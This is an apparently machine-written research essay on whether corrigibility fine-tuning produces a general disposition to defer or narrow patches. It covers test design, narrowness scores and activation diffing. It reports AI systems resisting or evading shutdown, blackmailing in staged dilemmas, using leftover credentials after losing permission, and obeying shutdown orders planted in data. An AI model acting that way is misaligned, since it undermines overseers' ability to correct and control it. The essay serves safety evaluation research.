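# How to tell a general disposition from context-specific patches inside a fine-tuned language model

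## What a disposition claim says about a trained model

Corrigibility is an AI system's acceptance of correction, modification, monitoring or shutdown by those with authority over it. Developers can train a language model toward it with examples of the behaviour they want, and the trained model may then do well on tests that resemble the examples. A good score could mean that the training produced a disposition, which is a tendency that operates across many situations, including kinds absent from the training data. It could also mean that the training produced patches, which are learned responses that depend on cues from particular training contexts. Model diffing, which compares a model before and after training to find what changed inside it, gives researchers some ways to tell a disposition from patches.

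Suppose a company trains a chat model on several thousand dialogues in which an operator announces a shutdown and the model replies that this is fine. The company then deploys the model as an agent that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, and lets it edit a production database. Halfway through a long job, the operator revokes its write permission without mentioning shutdown, but an old password in the agent's files still works. A model with a general tendency to defer would stop and report the job as unfinished. A model that had only learned to reply politely to shutdown announcements may well use the password, because it has learned nothing about permissions.

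MacDiarmid and colleagues encountered a related problem in 2025. Their model had learned to cheat for reward in coding tasks and had become misaligned in ways unrelated to coding. Kaplan (2026) recounts in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that after a further round of safety training with chat-style prompts, the model did well on chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

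### The vocabulary

The usual definition of corrigibility covers more than shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the 2015 definition by Nate Soares and colleagues. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them, it tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves their ability to correct it as it develops. Dialogues about shutdown test perhaps half of the first requirement.

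Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Any fine-tuning changes a model somewhat, whatever the examples contain. Careful researchers therefore include a reference fine-tune, in which they train the same model for the same length of time on matched data that lacks the content under test.

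As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers are the model's activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream, from which later layers read. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, write one layer's update in two steps:

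h′ = h + Attn(LN(h))

h(next layer) = h′ + MLP(LN(h′))

Here h is the residual stream at one token, LN rescales it, Attn (attention) brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is a small network that transforms each token's numbers separately.

A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a single direction, that tracks a property of the input or of the response. The simplest way to find one is to collect examples with and without the property, average the activations in each group and subtract:

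w = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

A sparse autoencoder finds features without such labels. Researchers train this second network to rewrite each activation vector z as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once. An encoder computes the feature strengths, a = σ(zE + b), where σ sets most entries to zero, and a decoder uses them to reconstruct the original vector, z ≈ aD + c. Each row of D is the direction of one feature, but someone still has to work out what that feature represents. In *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on a single layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

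Steering and ablation test whether a model actually uses a feature. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, h′ = h + αw, and a negative α pushes the other way. The effect varies a great deal with where in the network the researcher adds it, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Ablation removes the feature. For a direction u of length one, it subtracts whatever part of h lies along u:

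h′ = h − (h·u)u

If behaviour changes when the feature goes, the feature was doing some work, which a mere correlation between feature and behaviour could not establish.

### Four hypotheses behind one score

If the model at the company with the database accepted shutdown in 98 per cent of test dialogues, at least four accounts of its training would fit that result.

The training may have produced a general disposition to defer. If so, something inside the model now operates whenever a person with authority tries to correct, modify, monitor or stop it (an oversight situation), and it would operate for the revoked permission just as it does for a shutdown.

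Training may have produced separate patches, so that one response is triggered by "we are taking you offline" and another by "we will retrain you next week". Enough patches can cover a test set completely, particularly if the same people wrote the tests and the training data and drew on the same pool of situations for both.

A gated disposition is broad but operates only when some cue is present or absent. The cue could be the chat format, or signs that the conversation is a test. For example, a model might accept every form of oversight in chat but none when it acts as an agent. When the behaviour is harmful, researchers call this pattern conditional misalignment.

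Lastly, the model may have acquired a broad disposition of the wrong kind, such as a habit of agreeing with whoever is speaking. In the company's dialogues, the speaker always has authority and always wants agreement, so agreeing with anyone and deferring to authority produce the same replies. Such a model would stop when the operator revoked its permission, but it would also start again if a stranger told it to.

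The hypotheses lead to different predictions. In the last column, a held-out scenario is a test scenario that the researchers did not use for training or for finding the feature.

| Hypothesis | Paraphrases | New contexts | Shared features | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General disposition to defer | Behaviour is stable | Behaviour extends to unfamiliar kinds of oversight, if the person has authority | The same feature or set of features is active across oversight situations | Deference falls in many kinds of held-out scenario; ordinary agreement changes little |
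| Bundle of patches | Stable while the cue survives the rewording | Behaviour weakens or vanishes away from the training situations | Different situations involve different features | Removing a feature affects its own situation and few others |
| Gated disposition | Stable while the gate is open | Broad on one side of the gate, absent on the other | Shared features, active only under the right cue | Deference falls wherever the gate is open; nothing happens where it is shut |
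| Agreeing with whoever is speaking | Stable | Broad, and extends to people without authority | Shared features, active also when the model flatters or endorses a false claim | Deference and agreement with false claims fall together |

These predictions follow from the definitions, and a real model may match them only roughly. Testing paraphrases does little to distinguish the rows. Testing new contexts does more, if the tester varies both the speaker and the situation. Ablation distinguishes deference from agreeableness only if the researchers also measure something other than deference.

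### Breadth is a matter of degree

The four hypotheses are landmarks, and a trained model can sit between them. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far a behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers in one subject, such as medicine, that were either unsafe or sycophantic (excessively agreeable or flattering). They then compared how often the behaviour appeared in that subject with how often it appeared in others. Across models and training settings the two rates followed roughly this relationship:

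Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into the matching position on a bell curve, stretching out differences near 0 and 100 per cent. The slope β measures how much of a change in the training subject carries over to other subjects. If α is zero, a 90 per cent rate in the training subject corresponds to 90 per cent in other subjects when β is 1, and to about 74 per cent when β is 0.5.

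No point on such a line marks where a patch becomes a disposition. For unsafe advice, the slope from medical to do-it-yourself questions was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the bottom three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the top three. Sycophancy rates, by contrast, were nearly the same outside the training subject as inside it, whichever of these layers they trained. Narrow training therefore seems to make a model broadly agreeable rather easily, and a corrigibility dataset that rewards agreement could do the same. However, Mukherjee and colleagues varied the subject of the questions but kept the question-and-answer format. Going from legal advice to financial advice is a much smaller change than going from a chat about shutdown to a revoked database permission.

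Context can also affect a model's behaviour more than a real disposition does. *EigenBench* (2025), a method for comparing the values of language models, includes a test of five models under five persona instructions each. The persona explained 79 per cent of the variance in the scores and the model explained 21 per cent. A claim such as "this model has a disposition to defer" should therefore include an estimate of how much of the model's behaviour the disposition explains, and over what range of situations.

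### One disposition can have several internal causes

Finding a single mechanism that controls a behavior does not prove that the model has a general disposition, nor does failing to find one rule it out.

A single label for behaviour can cover several mechanisms. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared cases in which a model agrees with a user's correct claim with cases in which it agrees with a false claim although it can give the right answer. In both cases the model repeats what the user said. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. Steering along either direction mainly changed the corresponding behaviour. The two conditions also differ, by design, in whether the user's claim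 is true, so part of the separation could reflect how the model represents truth. The steering result is still evidence against a single "agreement" feature behind both behaviours.

A single mechanism can also take up more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that refusal of harmful requests spans a cone with several dimensions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) uses "disposition claim" for the statement that a model carries something into contexts it never trained on. Nadaf repeats a caution from earlier ablation work that the success of one direction does not rule out a more complex, multi-dimensional cause. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, similarly treats emotion as a region or path in a network's internal states that shifts with context, rather than a single vector.

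A general disposition with five causes and a bundle of five patches both involve five features, so counting features cannot distinguish them. The difference is that most of the disposition's features contribute in most oversight situations, whereas each patch contributes only in its own situation. Redundancy also complicates ablation, because removing one of the disposition's five features may change very little while the other four still produce the behaviour. An experimenter has to remove all five together before drawing any conclusion from a null result.

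### Deference to legitimate authority

An agent that obeyed anyone who typed "stop" would be easy to sabotage. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, defines corrigible goals as ones that allow changes requested through designated channels. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, go further and want a model that accepts shutdown and modification without any resistance, but only from its designated principal, the person or people it answers to. Thorstad ties the requirement to stated circumstances, because the desirable response to a shutdown request may depend on them.

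So the disposition that developers want has a condition built into it, and "general" cannot mean "unconditional". Whether a gated disposition is a defect depends on what its condition tracks. A model that defers only to legitimate authority is working as intended, while one that defers only in chat windows has a defect. The two models might still look alike inside, because in each a cue triggers a broad tendency.

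The condition also affects how to write tests. A test that gives full marks for accepting every shutdown request will favour the agreeable model over the corrigible one. Kaplan partly avoids this problem in a set of questions about oversight. The setting establishes who has authority, for example through an operator instruction in the system prompt, and a user's unsupported claim to authority does not count. Potham and Harms propose a more precise test but report no results for it. The principal tells the model how to treat third parties and later gives a conflicting instruction, and the testers check whether the model prioritises the new one.

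### What behaviour leaves open, and what internal evidence could add

A broad enough set of behavioural tests would rule out many hypotheses about what a model has learned. It cannot single out one, because testers sample only some conditions and the remaining hypotheses disagree about the rest. Zare argues that different internal organisations can produce the same output, so approved outputs alone do not establish a durable disposition. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) offers a human parallel that suits corrigibility well. It contrasts a person who revises a belief because the evidence changed with one who changes position to satisfy authority. A test that records only the revision would give both people the same score.

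A condition that a tester leaves out can greatly change how a model behaves. In an experiment that Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen models partway through a series of maths problems that requesting another problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A tester who had used only the version with the instruction would have found that o3 and GPT-5 almost always accepted shutdown.

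Kaplan found a similar dependence on whether the model reasons step by step before answering, a setting many testers would not think to vary. He fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice in which three quarters of the answers were subtly harmful, and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on correct advice. He tested both models on the same questions with reasoning on and off, without changing their weights. With reasoning on, the two were indistinguishable in how often they declined resources and influence that their task did not need. With reasoning off, the harmfully trained model declined them about 30 percentage points less often than the other model, and it accepted being stopped or modified about 10 points less often.

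Asking a model about itself is not enough to establish whether it has a general disposition. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' statements about themselves were largely generic. Other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour better than its own did (+0.35 against +0.24 on the study's scale).

Internal evidence could separate causes that produce the same output, as with genuine and sycophantic agreement. It could also reveal a change that a particular set of answers doesn't show. In Kaplan's study, the activation readings moved steadily as the harmful share of the training data rose, even at levels where the answers given with reasoning on did not change. However, he took those readings with reasoning off, and behaviour had also shifted in that condition. The study also used only two small models.

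An internal measure may work only on data similar to the data used to build it. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) reports on a confidence signal taken from small models' activations at the end of a response. On data like that used to build it, the signal scored 0.683 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but on fresh data it scored 0.516. A feature found in shutdown dialogues likewise needs to be tested on fresh data before anyone calls it a feature for deference.

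Most of the available experiments concern traits other than corrigibility, namely sycophancy, refusal, and above all emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. They can show that a method finds a broad cause where one exists, but not that corrigibility training produces such a cause. Harmful fine-tuning works against a model's earlier safety training and can change the model a lot, whereas corrigibility training works in the same direction as that earlier training, so there may be less to find. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, for example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the corrigible answer 88 per cent of the time before any intervention. The emergent-misalignment experiments also have no counterpart to the condition about legitimate authority.

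In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) derived one steering direction from equal numbers of scenarios about the model's own shutdown and the shutdown of other processes. He used it to push the model's choice from "keep running" to "stop". He tested it on 96 held-out shutdown scenarios, presenting each with the answers in both orders. The choice changed in two scenarios, each time in only one order. Two more changes occurred in the validation set. All four concerned the model's own shutdown, which might suggest that self-shutdown and other-shutdown responses have separate causes, but four cases are far too few to tell. The experiment also used only one released model, with under a billion parameters, and did not compare behavior before and after corrigibility training.

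## Measure whether the behaviour survives paraphrase and new contexts

Behavioural tests need no access to a model's activations, and they identify the behaviour that researchers later have to explain by studying its internals. If the company's chat model defers only when an operator announces a shutdown, there is no general deference to look for. But the tests can only show this if they include situations where a general disposition and a set of context-specific patches would lead to different answers.

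### Building the test set

The tester can start by listing everything the training data held constant. In the company's dialogues, an operator always announced the shutdown in a chat, and the model never lost work by agreeing. A patch could depend on any of these constants, so the tester has to change all of them.

| What varies | In the training data | Kept for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of correction | Shutdown | Revoked permission, retraining, closer monitoring, an order to undo finished work |
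| Who asks | The operator | A colleague with authority from the operator, a stranger, a line of text in a file |
| Stakes | Nothing is lost | The job is nearly done, or stopping costs money |
| Format | Chat | An agent with software tools |
| Reasoning before the answer | Off | Off and on |

It helps to change one row at a time before combining changes. The revoked database permission differs from the training dialogues in the kind of correction, the stakes and the format, so a failure there would not show which difference mattered.

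Requests from people without authority need a separate score, because a model that agrees with whoever is speaking would do well on a single acceptance rate. If an order to stop comes from a stranger or a line in a file, the agent should carry on or check with the operator.

The situations in the last column have to stay out of the training data entirely, so the tester should withhold every scenario of a given kind, such as all those about permissions. If the tester writes a thousand scenarios, trains on nine hundred and tests on the rest, every kind of situation in the test also occurs in training, and a model with one patch per kind would pass. A researcher who can do several training runs could withhold a different kind each time and see whether the model handles it.

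Anthropic's work on its Claude models gives a good reason to test behaviour in new contexts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in staged dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, which reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of them to about 1 per cent. A far smaller dataset, in which the model advises a user who faces a dilemma, did as well on the same test.

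The staged dilemmas alone therefore could not separate the two kinds of training, but a broader automated audit did. In the audit, training on lookalike dilemmas had not reduced misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice performed better. These are a company's measurements of its own models, and they concern misbehaviour in general more than acceptance of correction. Still, they show that two models can score similarly on tests that resemble the training data and differently on tests that resemble it less. They also show good behaviour carrying over from chat to work with tools, since the advice data contained no tool use. This doesn't always happen, and Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of the earlier misbehaviour of the Claude 4 models to safety training that consisted mostly of chats.

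In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to the one described here, applied to shutdown. They fine-tuned four language models with DReST, a reward scheme intended to leave a model useful but neutral about how long it keeps running. They then placed the models in an unfamiliar setting where a model could give something up to influence when it was shut down. They report that the models did so in a share of answers 5 to 20 percentage points lower than after default fine-tuning, and 17 to 27 points lower when there was little to gain. The comparison with default fine-tuning makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after test. However, neutrality about shutdown is only part of corrigibility, since a model could stop making sacrifices to delay its shutdown and still use an old password after losing its permission.

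### Paraphrase is the weaker test

If the training examples were worded in many ways, a patch will probably depend on the event they describe, and it will survive paraphrase about as well as a disposition would. For example, "We're taking you offline at six" and "Your instance shuts down this evening" share almost no words, but any competent language model can classify them as the same event.

Passing a test in a new context can be much stronger evidence of a general disposition than passing a paraphrase test. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with a general disposition would pass a paraphrase test 95% of the time, and a model with context-specific patches would pass it 80% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of a general disposition by 95/80, or about 1.2. If the pass rates on a test with an unfamiliar kind of oversight were 80% and 20%, a pass would multiply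 the odds by 4. A researcher would need passes on about eight independent paraphrase tests to get the same evidence, and paraphrase tests of one behaviour are far from independent.

A failure on paraphrases is more informative than a pass. If the company's model accepts the first announcement and argues with the second, its behaviour depends on wording, which casts doubt on the claim that it has a general disposition. Paraphrases are also an easy way to find out how noisy the answers to a question are.

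### The narrowness score

A single figure for how far a behaviour stays tied to its training context comes from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*:

narrowness = B(training context) − average of B over the other contexts

The narrowness score is the rate of the behaviour in the training context minus its average rate in other contexts. Suppose the company's model accepts 92 per cent of shutdown announcements in chat, its training context. It also accepts 88 per cent of announcements that the operator will retrain it, 85 per cent of requests for closer monitoring, and 30 per cent of permission changes during agent work. The last three rates average 67.7 per cent, so the narrowness score is 92 − 67.7 = 24.3 points.

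A model with rates of 68, 68 and 67 per cent in the three other contexts would have the same score, but it would defer somewhat less in all three than in its training context. The company's model defers almost as often as in training in two contexts and mostly ignores the operator in the third, which has the production database. The tester should therefore report the lowest rate, here 30 per cent, next to the score.

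The lowest rate needs its own error bar, because the minimum of several noisy measurements tends to be too low. If a model's true rate were 85 per cent in each of ten contexts, and the tester asked 30 independent questions in each, the lowest measured rate would typically be around 75 per cent. A lowest rate of 74 per cent could therefore be due to chance, but 30 per cent is too low for chance to be a plausible explanation.

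A narrowness score near zero can also be misleading. A model that accepts 20 per cent of corrections everywhere scores zero, so Zhao and colleagues take a low score to show breadth only when the behaviour is strong both inside and outside the training context. They also exclude prompts that explicitly request the behaviour. This matters for corrigibility because, in the experiment Thorstad discusses, a plain instruction to comply with shutdown reduced GPT-5's resistance to zero.

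The formula describes how the trained model behaves, and some of that behaviour may predate the training. The gains over a reference fine-tune are a better measure of what the training changed. Suppose a reference fine-tune of the company's model accepts 60 per cent of the shutdown announcements, and 84, 82 and 29 per cent of the corrections in the other contexts. In that case, the corrigibility data added 32 points in the training context and only 4, 3 and 1 points elsewhere. The formula gives 32 − 2.7 = 29.3 for these gains, which is nearly the whole gain in the training context. The training therefore had a very narrow effect, even though the trained model looks fairly broad.

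### What six paraphrases are worth

Rewording questions is an easy way to enlarge a test. Kaplan, for example, turned 30 questions about oversight into 180 prompts by having a language model write six versions of each. The 180 answers contain less information than answers to 180 different questions would, because a model will probably answer all six versions of a question the same way.

The standard correction for grouped data is

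effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of answers, m the number of versions per question, and ρ the correlation between answers to versions of the same question. With a correlation of 0.5, the 180 answers are worth 180 / (1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 51. If the model accepts correction 90 per cent of the time, 180 independent answers would put a 95 per cent margin of error of about 4.4 points on that rate. With 51, the margin is 8.2 points.

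Adding more paraphrases would hardly help. At the same correlation, sixty versions of each of the 30 questions would produce 1,800 answers, equivalent to about 59 independent answers, and the equivalent number could not exceed 60 however many versions were used. Doubling the number of questions and keeping six versions of each would raise it to about 103.

The correlation between answers to different versions of a question varies with the model and the comparison. On self-interest questions, Kaplan found that it tripled the variance of some comparisons, so 180 answers gave about as much information as 60 independent ones, but it made almost no difference to others. To account for this in his error bars, he draws 10,000 random samples of questions, keeping all versions of each question together, and measures how much the result varies.

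Thirty questions about shutdown may be fairly independent of one another, but they all concern one kind of oversight situation. How strongly the results support a claim that the model defers across kinds of correction depends on how many kinds were tested.

### Telling a change from noise

In an October 2026 preprint, Kaplan tried to measure how fine-tuning changes a model's acceptance of oversight. He used 30 questions on oversight and 30 on self-interest, each in six versions. The oversight questions ask whether a model would accept being stopped or modified, and the self-interest questions test whether it declines resources, access or influence that its task does not need. A separate language model classified the answers. It labelled those on oversight as acceptance, conditional acceptance or refusal. Only full acceptance counted, so a model that offered to stop after saving its work got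 no more credit than one that refused.

Before looking for changes, Kaplan ran a null test in which every model answered every prompt twice. Both samples came from the same weights, so any gap between them was noise. The gap on self-interest was typically about 3 points. The 95 per cent intervals wrongly indicated a change in 2 of 40 cases on self-interest and 1 of 40 on oversight, about as often as expected by chance.

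He then fine-tuned the models on answers to 6,000 medical questions, with a different share of subtly harmful answers in each run. The reference fine-tune used correct answers to the same questions and the same amount of training. Correct medical advice alone reduced refusals of harmful requests by 31 points in Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning off, and by 19 points in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. If Kaplan had compared the harmful fine-tunes with the original models, he would have attributed these reductions to the harmful advice.

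For each comparison he also gives the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and 0.84 for the 80 per cent detection rate. On oversight it was between 5 and 6 points for Qwen with reasoning on, nearly 9 with reasoning off, and between about 8 and 11 for Llama. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions.

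The results for Qwen, in percentage points relative to the reference fine-tune, were as follows.

| Harmful share of the training data | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Oversight, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | −1.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | −2.8 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −10.1 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −19.7 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −17.2 |

At a harmful share of 75 per cent, the measured change in self-interest was 30.4 points with reasoning off but only 1.2 points with it on. The model reasons by default, so a tester who kept that setting would have concluded that the training had no effect.

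Acceptance of oversight changed less, and the evidence that it changed is weaker. The drops of 1.7 and 2.8 points at the lower doses are well below what the test could detect. With reasoning on, acceptance at the 75 per cent dose was 0.3 points higher than in the reference, with a 90 per cent interval from −2.9 to +3.6. Even the fully harmful fine-tune accepted oversight only about 3 points less often than the reference (85.8 against 88.5 per cent), which Kaplan treats as only suggestive. For Llama, he also had another model grade the answers from 1 to 7. Llama's average oversight grade was 0.12 higher than the reference at the 75 per cent dose and 0.41 lower at 100 per cent, so the pattern in Qwen may not fully carry over to Llama.

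A little reasoning was enough to remove much of the effect. In a separate experiment on the 75 per cent fine-tune, the drop in oversight was 10.5 points with no reasoning, 5.9 points after at most 256 tokens of it, and 2.3 points after at most 1,024. Kaplan also replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots. The drop was then 11.5 points, against 15.1 with nothing in that place and 0.6 with the model's own reasoning. (The no-reasoning condition gave 10.1, 10.5 and 15.1 points in three experiments, which is a fair indication of how noisy these figures are.)

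Kaplan offers some explanations that could all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also allow the model's earlier safety training to take effect. And because reasoning pushes the scores of every version of the model towards the top of the scale, it leaves less room for differences between them. If the first explanation is right, the deference taught by corrigibility training on plain dialogues might also largely disappear once the model reasons. Checking this requires testing the model both with and without reasoning.

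Gains from corrigibility training would be hard to measure with this method because the original Qwen, with reasoning on, already accepted oversight in 91.4 per cent of its answers. Training could add at most 8.6 points, and the test cannot reliably detect a change smaller than 5 or 6. The questions would have to be hard enough for the untrained model to fail many of them. They would also need a separate score from questions about other traits, because in a preliminary run across seven traits, the overall score barely moved while self-interest fell by about 18 points and oversight acceptance by about 16.

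The study covers two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and its main tests are all chats in which a model describes what it would do. The fine-tuning also worked against the models' earlier safety training. The method should also work for corrigibility training, but the effects may differ in size.

### Shutdown requests inside recorded agent work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) test what an agent does when someone interrupts real work with a request to shut down. They cut a recorded log of an agent's messages, commands and tool results at a chosen point in a task and insert the request. The model under test reads the shortened log as the history of its own work and responds. It can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's cryptographic signature, which shows whether the request came from the trusted operator. The software around the model blocks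 any further work on the task, so the test records what the agent tries to do.

The researchers tested seven recent models on 50 recordings from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with a coding agent). They cut each recording at ten points and tried six different requests at each, for a total of 63,000 tests. In the table below, the first three columns of figures give the percentage of responses that postponed or refused the shutdown or went on with the task. The fourth gives the same percentage for runs where the agents had no way to check a signature. For the last column, the researchers hid a shutdown order in files and query results that the agent read during its task, again with no signature check, so stopping was the mistake.

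| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench 2, no signature check | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
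| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

Resistance varied widely with the wording and timing of the request. Qwen's average of 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench includes 27.5 per cent when the reason given was a production incident and 2.3 per cent when it was that the task had been cancelled. On the developers' sessions, Qwen resisted a plain "stop now" more often (18.2 per cent) than a request citing the production incident (5.6 per cent). On Terminal-Bench, it resisted 21.6 per cent of the requests that came in the first tenth of the log and 2.9 per cent of those in the last. DeepSeek became more resistant as its SWE-bench tasks went on, from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent. Someone who tested either model with one request at one point could therefore have reported almost any of these figures.

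The percentages also leave out responses that neither stopped nor did further work. On Terminal-Bench these made up 14.4 per cent of Qwen's responses and 20 per cent of DeepSeek's, so Qwen stopped in only 73.9 per cent of the tests and DeepSeek in 71.5 per cent.

The jump without a signature check suggests that uncertainty about who was asking explains some of the resistance. It can't explain all of it, because 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses in the developers' sessions came after the agent had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. Some of these agents cited unfinished work.

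The planted orders help test whether a model just agrees with whoever is speaking. Gemini handled genuine requests almost perfectly, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 orders it found in data. Qwen, the worst performer on genuine requests in the same setting, stopped for none. A test with only genuine requests would have ranked Gemini far above Qwen and would not have shown this difference. Each model had only 32 trials, all with the same wording, so the exact ranking is tentative.

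Biyani and colleagues vary the task, the timing and the stated reason for the interruption, but not the kind of correction. All six requests tell the agent to end its task, and none revokes a permission or announces retraining. All the tasks involve software. The three sources also use different interfaces and scoring rules, so part of the difference between them may come from the test itself.

The seven models were finished products, so the experiment cannot show what any particular training did to them. A researcher could adapt it by giving identical logs to a model before corrigibility training, after it, and after a reference fine-tune. On the two benchmarks, Biyani and colleagues gave each model a log of its own earlier work, which is reasonable for comparing products. In a before-and-after comparison, however, using different logs would mix the effect of training on deference with its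 effect on how the model goes about the task.

### Does the same feature carry the behaviour each time?

A model may accept all six versions of a question for six different reasons. With access to the activations, a researcher can check this fairly cheaply. For version p of question q, run the trained model and the reference fine-tune on the same prompt, take the activations h at its last token, and measure how far they differ along a candidate feature u:

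s(q, p) = (h_trained(q, p) − h_reference(q, p)) · u

The researcher should find u using questions other than the ones being tested, or the measure will look good partly because u was fitted to those questions. If one feature carries the behaviour, s should be similar in size for all six versions, and where it is smaller, the model should also defer less often. Comparing versions of the same question keeps the situation fixed, so differences between situations cannot explain a relationship between s and how often the model defers.

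If the behaviour is stable but s is not, that would suggest that different wordings trigger different responses, or that u is only one of several features that produce the behaviour. If s is stable but the behaviour is not, that would suggest that something later in the network, or in the model's reasoning, determines whether the feature has any effect. Kaplan's Qwen is an example, since its internal readings had shifted while its answers with reasoning on had not.

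However, his readings can't be used to settle the question about paraphrases, because he averaged them over 115 separate prompts. They do show that an internal measure can follow behaviour only loosely. At the 50 per cent dose, the corrigibility reading had moved 37 per cent of its full shift, while acceptance of oversight with reasoning off had moved 16 per cent of its full shift. At the 75 per cent dose, the figures were 56 and 59 per cent. Two training runs that differed only in their random starting point gave corrigibility readings 21 per cent of the full shift apart, so a researcher who wants to interpret s should train more than one copy of the model.

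A feature that tracks mentions of shutdown would also be stable across paraphrases, since every version mentions it. The check needs control prompts on the same subject in which nobody tries to correct the model, such as a question about shutting down a web server. The trained model and its reference should differ much less along u on these control prompts.

### How a patch can pass

A patch passes a paraphrase test most easily when it depends on words that every paraphrase keeps. Rewording usually changes the sentence around the important term but keeps the term itself. For example, five of the six requests used by Biyani and colleagues order the agent to cease its activity and terminate immediately, and all six end with a line that identifies a signed operator directive. If a company trained a model on requests in this style and then tested it on these six, a patch for that closing line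 would produce a perfect score on every task and at every cutting point.

A tester can guard against this by listing the words that all versions share with each other or with the training data, and then writing versions without them. "Leave the database as it is, Priya will take it from here" is a request to stop that contains none of the usual vocabulary. The tester can also include prompts that use this vocabulary without asking the model to stop, such as a customer's question about how to terminate a phone contract. If the model answers by agreeing to halt its work, it has learned to respond to the word rather than to the request.

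Patches can also depend on style. A single language model wrote all of Kaplan's paraphrases, and one writer's texts tend to share stylistic habits. This is a reason to use several writers, including people.

None of these tests catches a patch that depends on the meaning of a shutdown request, because a faithful paraphrase keeps that meaning. Only a different kind of correction, one that no stage of training covered, can expose it. Outsiders who test a released model rarely know what its training covered, so they can't be sure that any situation is new to it. Researchers who do the fine-tuning can at least leave one kind of correction out of their own data, then use the reference fine-tune to see how the model handles it when trained without the corrigibility examples.

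## Find what training changed inside the model

A researcher can use model diffing to find candidate features, then check whether one of them carries a behaviour across paraphrases. To do the diffing, the researcher runs the model from before fine-tuning and the model from after it on the same text, and looks for directions along which their activations differ.

### Subtracting activations on the same text

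The simplest diff is a subtraction at each token:

δ = h_after − h_before

The difference between the two models is meaningful because fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so a given direction usually keeps roughly its old meaning. The difference between two unrelated models would not be meaningful.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) applied this subtraction to text unrelated to the training. They studied 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. Twenty had learned a false fact, for example about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six showed emergent misalignment after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Another six had learned to give hints about a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of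 numbers. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of general text, then averaged the differences between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

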